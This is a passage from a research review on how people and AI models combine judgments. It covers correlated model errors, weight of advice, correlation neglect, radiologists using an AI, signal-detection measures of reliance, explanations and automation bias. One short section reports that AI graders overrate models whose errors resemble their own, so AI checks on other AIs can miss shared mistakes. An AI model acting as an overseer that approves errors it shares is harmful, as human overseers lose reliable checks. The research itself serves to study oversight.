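The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Even excellent forecasters err together when an unlikely event happens. Some of the shared errors in Kohli's figure may be reasonable readings, because the "correct" answer for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed.

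Kohli's results show that agreement among models can be misleading. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent voters of similar accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best model was more accurate than the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

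Using models from different companies may not help much. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. The models' accuracy seems to matter more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for whether they had the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that removes the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. The cause is still unclear, and the trend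 has exceptions. On Hossain and colleagues' second dataset, the three Gemini models shared errors only slightly more than the open-weight models did.

The error correlation between leading and open-weight models was just 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% that the GPT, Claude and Grok models reached by themselves. On the second dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A simple majority gives every adviser the same weight, so adding an independent adviser can lower the panel's accuracy if that adviser isn't accurate enough.

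A majority vote can miss correct answers that some models give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the 98.4% must be luck, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include a correct guess. The rest is real information, but using it requires knowing which model to believe on each question.

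Shared errors also affect AIs that check other AIs. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that AI graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. When one model gives an overseer an answer and another approves it, both models may therefore have made the same mistake.

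### What lens model studies found about redundancy

These ceilings describe ideal judges. To see how real people cope with overlapping cues, Karelaia and Hogarth divided their judgment tasks into those with uncorrelated cues, those with some redundancy (an average correlation below 0.4) and those with high redundancy. Mean achievement was 0.61 with no redundancy, 0.53 with some and 0.54 with high. As redundancy increased, matching fell from 0.89 to 0.78 and then 0.76.

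Part of this pattern is due to the number of cues. People match the best weights less well when there are many cues, and tasks with many cues usually have some redundancy. Only 15% of tasks with more than three cues had none, compared with 56% of tasks with two cues and 80% of tasks with three. After controlling for the number of cues, predictability and residual agreement, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant effect of redundancy on achievement or consistency, but matching was still lower where redundancy was higher.

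That last finding depends somewhat on the statistical method, with a p-value of 0.009 under one and 0.072 under another. There is still some reason to take it seriously, because overlap tends to keep G high even when the weights are wrong. The analysis held predictability constant, which removed the effect that the ceiling formula describes, that overlapping cues contain less information. It therefore tested only whether people handle overlapping cues worse. The results tentatively suggest that people weight these cues worse, but their overall accuracy is no lower.

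### When overlap helps

Brunswik considered redundancy useful. He used the term *vicarious functioning* for the way people substitute one cue for another, so that they can still make a judgment when a cue is missing or unreliable. In the running example, overlap lowers the best achievable correlation but also reduces the loss if the AI's verdict becomes unavailable. The correlation then falls from 0.92 to 0.60 when the sources are uncorrelated, but only from 0.703 to 0.60 when ρ is 0.8. An AI that reads the same documents can also catch a reviewer's slips, such as a misread date, if it does not make the same ones.

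Redundancy may also make a task easier to learn. Karelaia and Hogarth multiplied matching by consistency to measure how well people used the cues, regardless of how predictable the task was. In highly redundant tasks, this measure averaged 0.46 where people had no chance to learn and 0.83 where they did. With some redundancy, the figures were 0.58 and 0.69, and with uncorrelated cues, learning made no difference. These comparisons are between different studies, though, and only 8% of the laboratory learning studies had high redundancy. The benefit also requires a chance to learn, which people checking AI outputs often lack.

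The standard regression method may miss some of the advantage of redundant cues, because it gives each cue a fixed weight and so counts even a sensible switch from one cue to another as inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge this problem, and Scholten and colleagues argue that regression captures vicarious functioning (substituting one cue for another) only indirectly. The meta-analysis's failure to find a benefit is therefore weak evidence that redundancy never helps.

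### Why overlap alone cannot cause a loss

In the two-source formula, R is never lower than the better of the two validities, because the less accurate source adds a squared term that cannot be negative. Amin and colleagues argue more generally that information cannot have negative value for someone who uses it optimally, since that person can always ignore it. They express the actual benefit of AI advice as its marginal value minus a penalty for using it imperfectly, so advice makes people perform worse only if the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

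Overlap does make it easier for small mistakes to cancel the potential gain. At ρ = 0.4, the reviewer in the running example can lose 0.08 through imperfect use of the evidence and still equal the AI. At ρ = 0.8, the reviewer can lose only 0.003, so almost any mistake leaves them scoring below the AI. Overlap can also cause mistakes, when people count evidence twice because they do not realise that the AI has already used it.

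People do make such mistakes in practice. When they use automated aids, they often perform worse than they would if they combined the aid's judgments with their own in the statistically ideal way. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* describes experiments motivated by this shortfall, in which participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time.

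Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the reviewer's achievement with advice is 0.65. The reviewer has gained 0.05 over the 0.60 available from the documents, but would have gained 0.10 by copying the AI. Overlap explains why the reviewer could hardly have gained more than 0.10. The 0.05 shortfall from that figure must come from how the reviewer used the advice.

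## Giving advice the wrong weight on average

The reviewer in the running example may do worse than the AI by moving too little towards its verdict in every case, or by treating the verdict as new evidence when much of it is based on documents the reviewer has already read. Either mistake lowers performance even if the reviewer can tell which verdicts to trust.

### How far people move towards advice

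Researchers measure the weight people give to advice in judge-adviser experiments. The judge estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that the judge closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who guesses 300 km, sees advice of 400 km and settles on 330 km has given the advice a weight of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). If the judge and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, because an even average cancels as much of their separate errors as possible.

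Most people stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this *egocentric discounting*. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found the same tendency by inferring the weight people gave to advice from their first and final answers. A common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also argued that people weigh the risk of bad advice more heavily than the benefit of good advice, so an average adviser may get little more weight than a poor one.

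*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effects from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. No other feature of the task or the participants independently predicted the overall weight. These data don't establish whether people give more weight to advice that is actually more accurate, because only 35% of the effects came with enough information to tell.

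The true average weight may be lower than 0.39. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as a weight of 0, which raises the average. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

An average weight also hides what individuals do. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-adviser studies. They separated the choice to decline, adopt or compromise from the size of any compromise. Overall, people compromised most often and fully adopted the advice fairly rarely, but in some studies they declined it more often than they compromised.

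### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

The best-known findings conflict on whether people discount advice from an AI more heavily than advice from a human. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an influential 2015 paper on *algorithm aversion*, which found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, and a 2019 paper on *algorithm appreciation*, which found that people preferred an algorithm's advice.

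*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, tries to reconcile them. It covers 163 studies, with more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. They therefore tended to favour it for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from consumer research, found that people resisted AI slightly on average (a standardised difference of −0.21). It describes this resistance as dependent on context, quick to change, and often produced by the way researchers study it.

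Someone may prefer a human doctor and still follow an AI's diagnosis, so preferences don't show how much weight people give AI advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) measured this directly. They gave online participants identical advice, telling half that it came from people and half that it came from an AI. They told both groups that the adviser was 80% accurate. The advice was actually the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted slightly.

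Participants changed their answers more often when advice was labelled as coming from AI for dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes, and more often when it was labelled as coming from a person for detecting sarcasm. These differences matched their beliefs, since most thought AI was better at the first three tasks and 80% thought people were better at detecting sarcasm. On the paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points under the AI label and 7.1 under the human label. When people did change an answer, they moved it by similar amounts under either label.

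A general dislike of AI is a weak explanation for why AI advice often fails to improve accuracy. People discount advice from other people too, and whether they use an AI's advice more or less than a person's depends largely on how good they think AI is at the task.

### What a wrong weight costs

The running example shows how much accuracy the reviewer loses by discounting. If the reviewer's evidence and the AI's verdict are on the same scale, and w is the weight of advice, the correlation between the reviewer's judgments and the truth is:

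ra = ((1−w)·r1 + w·r2) / √((1−w)² + w² + 2·w·(1−w)·ρ)

With validities of 0.60 and 0.70, this gives:

| Weight of advice | Achievement at ρ = 0.4 | Achievement at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own evidence only) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.30 | 0.728 | 0.658 |
| 0.39 | 0.756 | 0.672 |
| 0.50 | 0.777 | 0.685 |
| Best weight | 0.782 (at 0.59) | 0.703 (at 0.85) |
| 1 (copying the AI) | 0.700 | 0.700 |

At ρ = 0.8, a reviewer who gives their own judgment 70% of the weight and the AI's 30% reaches 0.658, and even equal weighting gives only 0.685. Both results are above the reviewer's 0.60 without the AI but below the AI's 0.70 alone. Ordinary discounting of the AI's advice is therefore enough to produce augmentation without synergy, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

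Discounting advice does much less harm when the sources overlap less. At ρ = 0.4, any weight on the AI's advice between about 0.22 and 1 makes the reviewer more accurate than the AI, so someone who discounts advice as much as the average participant still achieves synergy. At ρ = 0.8, the weight must be between 0.70 and 1, and few people in the judge-adviser studies gave advice that much weight.

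The table assumes that the reviewer compromises in every case. A reviewer who adopts the verdict in a random 39% of cases and ignores it in the rest also has an average weight of 0.39, but achieves only 0.639 at either level of overlap, because choosing at random doesn't let errors partly cancel as averaging does. Two groups with the same average weight can therefore benefit differently from the same advice.

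None of the losses at ρ = 0.8 is large. Every weight from 0.5 to 1 comes within 0.02 of the ceiling. Researchers call this the *flat maximum* because a graph of accuracy against the weights has a broad, nearly level top. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan pointed out that linear rules predict well even with poor weights, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Rules with random weights did better on average than human judges, and rules with equal weights did better still.

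Redundancy limits the damage from bad weights because overlapping cues can stand in for each other. With non-negative weights, the gap between the worst and best split shrinks from 0.32 when ρ is 0 to 0.18 when it is 0.4 and 0.10 when it is 0.8. However, overlap also moves the best weight towards the more accurate source, so an equal split falls slightly further short of the best split at 0.8 than at 0.4.

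However, a flat maximum does not guarantee synergy. At ρ = 0.8, a loss of 0.02 barely affects the quality of the judgments, but it is several times the 0.003 by which a perfect reviewer could beat the AI.

### Counting shared evidence twice

Discounting advice means giving it too little weight. *Correlation neglect* is a separate mistake about where the advice came from, in which a person treats sources that share evidence as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice.

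Suppose a patient starts with a 50% chance of having a disease, and two doctors each report a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they ran separate tests with unrelated errors, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If both read the same test result, the second report adds no information and the probability is still 80%. Someone who doesn't ask where the reports came from will end up at 94%.

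Amin and colleagues, whose framework subtracts a penalty for imperfect use from the marginal value of the AI's information, worked out this penalty for correlation neglect. In their model, the person and the AI each average some of the cues in a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. *Precision* is 1 divided by the variance of the error, and the model has three precisions: τ0 for what was known beforehand, τH for the person's evidence and τA for the AI's. The person knows all three but assumes that the AI's cues are new. The expected squared error of the advised person is then:

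1/T + 2·λ·τA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources really were independent. The second is the error added by overlap, which includes error from both the missing new information and the double counting.

If all three precisions are 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's cues, the person's expected error is 0.5000 alone, 0.4545 with perfect use of the advice, and 0.4815 with double counting. The AI's information has a marginal value of 0.0455, but the double-counting penalty removes 0.0270 of it, leaving a benefit of 0.0185.

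Whether the advice still helps depends on the overlap, λ, and on how good the AI is. When λ is below one half, the AI contributes more new cues than old ones, and its advice always helps. Above one half, the advice helps only if τA exceeds (τ0 + τH)·(2λ − 1). The table shows three cases in which the prior knowledge and the person's evidence both have a precision of 1.

| Overlap (λ) | AI precision at which advice helps the person | AI precision at which the AI alone is best |
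|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Any | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Above 0.68 | Above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | None | Above 1.00 |

When overlap is low, the advised person is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, until the AI becomes much more accurate than the person. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, a somewhat better one produces synergy, and an even better one should decide alone. In this example, synergy is impossible when overlap exceeds 0.75. At an overlap of 0.85, advice would help only if the AI's precision exceeded 1.40, but an AI that shares so many cues with this person cannot exceed 1.18.

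Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep failing to allow for the overlap, the AI alone will eventually do best. In the same model, a person who did allow for the overlap would always add something. The model also favors people by assuming that they know exactly how accurate each source is.

Most of the harm from double counting comes from exaggeration, which puts judgments too far from the prior expectation. In the worked example with equal precisions, a person who neglects correlation correctly gives their own estimate and the AI's equal weight, so the judgments correlate with the truth as strongly as possible. But the person moves two-thirds of the way from the prior expectation to the average of the two estimates, when the overlap justifies only 55%.

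The result is similar in the running example at ρ = 0.8, where a reviewer who weights both sources by their accuracy but assumes that their errors are unrelated achieves 0.694, just below the ceiling of 0.703. But the reviewer's judgments are too spread out. Their spread is 0.87 times that of the criterion, while an achievement of 0.694 justifies only 0.69 times. The skill score, which also counts errors of scale, is therefore 0.45 instead of the possible 0.49. About 0.01 of the loss comes from imperfect weights and 0.03 from the excess spread. The excess spread matters to an overseer who approves answers above a fixed level of confidence.

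### Radiologists with and without an AI

A large experiment with radiologists tested for discounting and double counting together. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) first reported it and stressed that AI predictions do not help uniformly. The figures below come from the revised paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which states more bluntly that the predictions brought no improvement on average.

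The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible abnormality and does not use the clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. For each case, they gave the probability that an abnormality was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

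Most participants (159) read X-rays from different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget their earlier readings. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changes when the AI's prediction appears.

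Chest abnormalities often have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of a panel of five experienced chest radiologists who saw the X-ray and the patient's history. The main findings held under several other ways of measuring accuracy, including one that kept only the cases on which the panel's opinion was clear.

For the two main abnormalities, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, a higher score than 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the abnormality gets a higher rating than one without it. A statistical rule that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Some of that information came from the clinical history, which reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

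When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. The advice therefore failed even the opening section's test for augmentation. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

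Discounting alone cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who gives new evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so any change of decision should be an improvement. To identify the other error, Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists revised their opinions, using the formula:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI)

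An ideal radiologist has b = d = 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists in that model gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, even though the two were correlated. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI inaccurate and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

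The two errors can partly offset each other. In the example with two 80% reports, someone using the radiologists' weights would arrive at 83%, close to the 80% that would be correct if both reports rested on one test. A low weight could be a crude allowance for overlap, but it does not seem to be only that, because b was still just 0.53 in a model that counted only the AI's new information.

Giving advice a low weight also can't correct a move in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have some abnormality, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 80% while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the usual rate, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent will count it as support and, at full weight, go up to 87%. But both estimates are based on the same X-ray. If the abnormality were as clear as the radiologist thinks, the AI would probably have given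 a much higher figure, so its 30% is a reason to lower the radiologist's estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that assuming independence would push the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the readings. In these, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25.1%, the assumption moved the radiologist in the right direction but not too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the move could be too large, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes add up to almost zero.

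This is good evidence that correlation neglect contributed to the harm, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed. The best-fitting model predicts changes of +0.023, −0.018 and +0.001 for the same three groups, which have the right signs but are much too small. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. It also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture all the information that the radiologist and the AI both drew from the X-ray. The finding of no average benefit comes directly from the randomised comparison, so these limitations do not affect it.

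Of the radiologists, 48% did better on average with the AI. For the group as a whole, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, one of the two main abnormalities, radiologists should handle 51% of cases if missing a diagnosis is serious enough, and they should read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the other 49% alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, far more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's advice.

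## Telling good advice from bad, case by case

The radiologists' readings improved on some X-rays and got worse on others, and the two effects cancelled out. A reviewer can give an AI's advice the right weight on average and still follow it in the wrong cases.

Suppose half the questions in the running example are about history, where the AI's verdict has a validity of 0.95, and half are about medicine, where it has a validity of 0.45. The average is still 0.70. The reviewer's own evidence has a validity of 0.60 on both topics and correlates with the AI's verdict at 0.4. Three reviewers each adopt the AI's verdict in half the cases and rely on their own evidence in the rest. The reviewer who follows the AI only on history achieves a validity of 0.775, the one who chooses cases at random achieves 0.65, and the one who follows the AI only on medicine achieves 0.525. Only the first does better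 than copying the AI every time, which gives 0.70.

A lens model with one fixed weight per cue gives all three reviewers the same weights, matching and consistency (0.84). The linear part of each reviewer's achievement is 0.65. The difference between them appears only in residual agreement (C), which is 0.37 for the first reviewer, 0 for the second and −0.37 for the third. The first reviewer's skill is in combining the verdict with the topic, which a linear model captures only as a residual.

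### Reliance as signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a more direct measure. Psychologists use it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where it separates how well people tell signal from noise from how readily they report a signal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people whose first answer differs from the AI's. Let h be the rate at which these people switch to the AI's answer when it is correct, and f the rate at which they switch when it is wrong. If the person alone is right with probability pH and the AI with probability pA, the advised person's accuracy is:

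accuracy = pH·pA + pH·(1−pA)·(1−f) + (1−pH)·pA·h

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. In the second, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

Berger and colleagues estimated these rates from ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predicting rearrest. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those, so f is 0.20. The gain over unaided people is therefore:

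0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.045

The gain was about 4.5 percentage points, whereas always deferring to the AI would have gained 21 − 13 = 8 points. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, unaided people must have been right about 69% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, people and AIs would have disagreed in about 40% of cases instead of 34%, so they shared some of their mistakes.

To beat a stronger AI, people have to reject its wrong advice at a higher rate than its correct advice, and the difference has to be large enough to offset how much more often the AI is right when they disagree. Here the AI was right in disagreements 1.6 times as often as it was wrong, so people had to reject its wrong answers at more than 1.6 times the rate of its correct ones. They rejected 80% of the wrong answers and 66% of the correct ones, a ratio of only 1.2.

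Two measures separate the possible causes: *discrimination*, d′ = z(h) − z(f), and *response bias*, c = −½·[z(h) + z(f)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people accept correct and incorrect advice equally often, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting advice. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The table shows what the same model predicts if either measure changes.

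| Discrimination | Response bias | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Gain over person alone (points) | Lead over AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | As observed | 34% | 20% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| As observed | Best possible | 91% | 82% | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | As observed | 42% | 15% | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Doubled | Best possible | 84% | 55% | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Perfect | Any | 100% | 0% | 21 | 13 |

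People were less accurate than the AI mainly because they were too reluctant to take its advice. Without that reluctance, they would still be only half a point more accurate than the AI, because they could barely tell its good advice from its bad. They would also accept 82% of the wrong advice that contradicted them. The level of reluctance that gives the best average accuracy could therefore be a poor choice for an overseer whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

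The 4.5-point figure is approximated from pooled rates. The paper's separate estimates of accuracy imply that advice added about 5.5 points when the AI was right and removed about 5.3 when it was wrong, a net gain of about 3 points. In four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues also had to compare separate groups with and without advice to infer how often people switched.

The main fault in how people used advice differed between tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and their AI 87%, so they could have gained a lot simply by taking more of its advice. On book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI and their response bias was already close to neutral. They would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad to match the tie-breaking procedure tested in the same paper.

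In these datasets, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in discrimination or response bias between high and low performers on the same task. This counts against Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are better at a task know better when to trust their own answer, at least as an explanation of differences between individuals.

### What the AI's confidence can add

An AI can help people tell its good advice from its bad by indicating which of its answers are doubtful. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish two properties of an AI's confidence. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If an AI is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. An AI that is right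 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to reject.

Li and Steyvers measure sensitivity by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is an AUC, like the radiologists' score, but it compares correct with incorrect answers instead of sick with healthy patients. Developers can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores, but sensitivity depends on how the scores rank the answers, so improving it usually means changing the model or its training.

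In one experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five AIs and learned the right answer after every trial.

| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity (AUC) | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
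| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With AI accuracy fixed at 66%, more informative confidence raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. An AI that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence identified its errors, helped as much as the best of the more accurate AIs. In theory, people should switch to the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than their own. If the 66% AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, someone who is right 55% of the time alone would accept all its correct answers and get 55% of the rest right, reaching 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55 = 85%.

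This seems to conflict with the 2024 meta-analysis, in which stating the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. The two results are compatible if the AI's stated confidence was not very informative in most earlier studies, or if participants had no chance to learn what it meant. Li and Steyvers gave feedback on every trial, which few of the earlier studies did. An AUC of 0.99 is also an extreme case, since confidence that informative separates the AI's wrong answers from its right ones almost perfectly.

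### Explanations

Explanations could help people tell good advice from bad if bad advice came with visibly worse reasons. In early studies, people were more accurate when the AI explained its answers. But the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them follow it more often would also have improved their accuracy.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer scored 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI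 was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. They mostly made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

In two experiments with language models, explanations did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance but not accuracy. People who saw only the AI's predictions followed correct ones more than incorrect ones, and explanations reduced this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the paper warns against treating this as a better ability to distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

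Some explanations have helped people tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more answers, right and wrong, when they saw the model's written reasoning or a one-sided explanation. Only explanations giving both sides helped them accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised participants' agreement with correct answers to LSAT questions from 62.5% to 89.2%. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose from 27.5% to 47.5%, though they still missed more than half of the AI's errors. One possible reason for the improvement is that a reader can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the puzzle itself, whereas highlighted words in a review are hard to verify.

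*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for reporting discrimination and response bias separately, because a new interface can change how much evidence people require before accepting advice, even if their accuracy stays the same.

The meta-analyses appear to disagree about explanations. In the 2026 data from Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations were associated with larger augmentation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks and found that explanations added just 0.09 standard deviations to the benefit of AI advice alone. The figure was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

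Haag's comparison is a better guide than the association in the 2026 data because it compares advice with and without an explanation, while the association is exploratory. Berger and colleagues' signal-detection analysis is consistent with Haag's result. Across 16 conditions that included explanations, they found no clear pattern of people getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Explanations may work better when people can learn from them. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found clearly negative synergy where people received explanations but were never told the right answers (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it is based on 24 effects and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Other differences between the studies could also explain why the two estimates differ.

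### Second opinions

A second adviser who disagrees with the AI could also prompt a person to examine doubtful advice more closely. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this with three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw the judgment of another person who had not seen the AI's.

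When Lu and colleagues always showed a second opinion, people followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Accuracy did not improve in the first experiment, and in the second experiment it fell in two of the four conditions with a second opinion. A second opinion that disagreed with the AI reduced reliance on it whether or not the AI was correct, while one that agreed did not increase reliance. Attributing the same opinions to a person or to another AI made little difference.

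The poor quality of the second opinions may partly explain this disappointing result. In one condition, the second adviser agreed with the AI only 30% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such an adviser can be right in at most 55% of cases, made up of the 30% where it agrees with the AI and the 25% where the AI is wrong. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about second opinions from a strong and independent adviser.

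In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. Across everyone offered this option, the pattern was similar to before. Participants who requested at least one second opinion, and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, relied less on wrong advice without rejecting correct advice more often. The result is promising, but these participants chose to ask for second opinions, so they may already have been more careful.

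### Automation bias and the loss of "I don't know"

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm. A high rate of following wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias, because people who are less accurate than the AI and poor at telling its good advice from its bad may get the best average results by accepting most of its answers, including most of its errors (see the table of response biases).

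In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a related effect in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

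In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6% and 3%. The drop was just as steep when the advice appeared automatically, from 35% to 1%. Without a financial incentive, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

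Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with access to the AI consulted it less when they had the choice and gave more correct answers (14–17%, up from 7–11%). But they still declined to answer only 8% of the questions at most, while people without the AI declined 21–41% under the same incentives.

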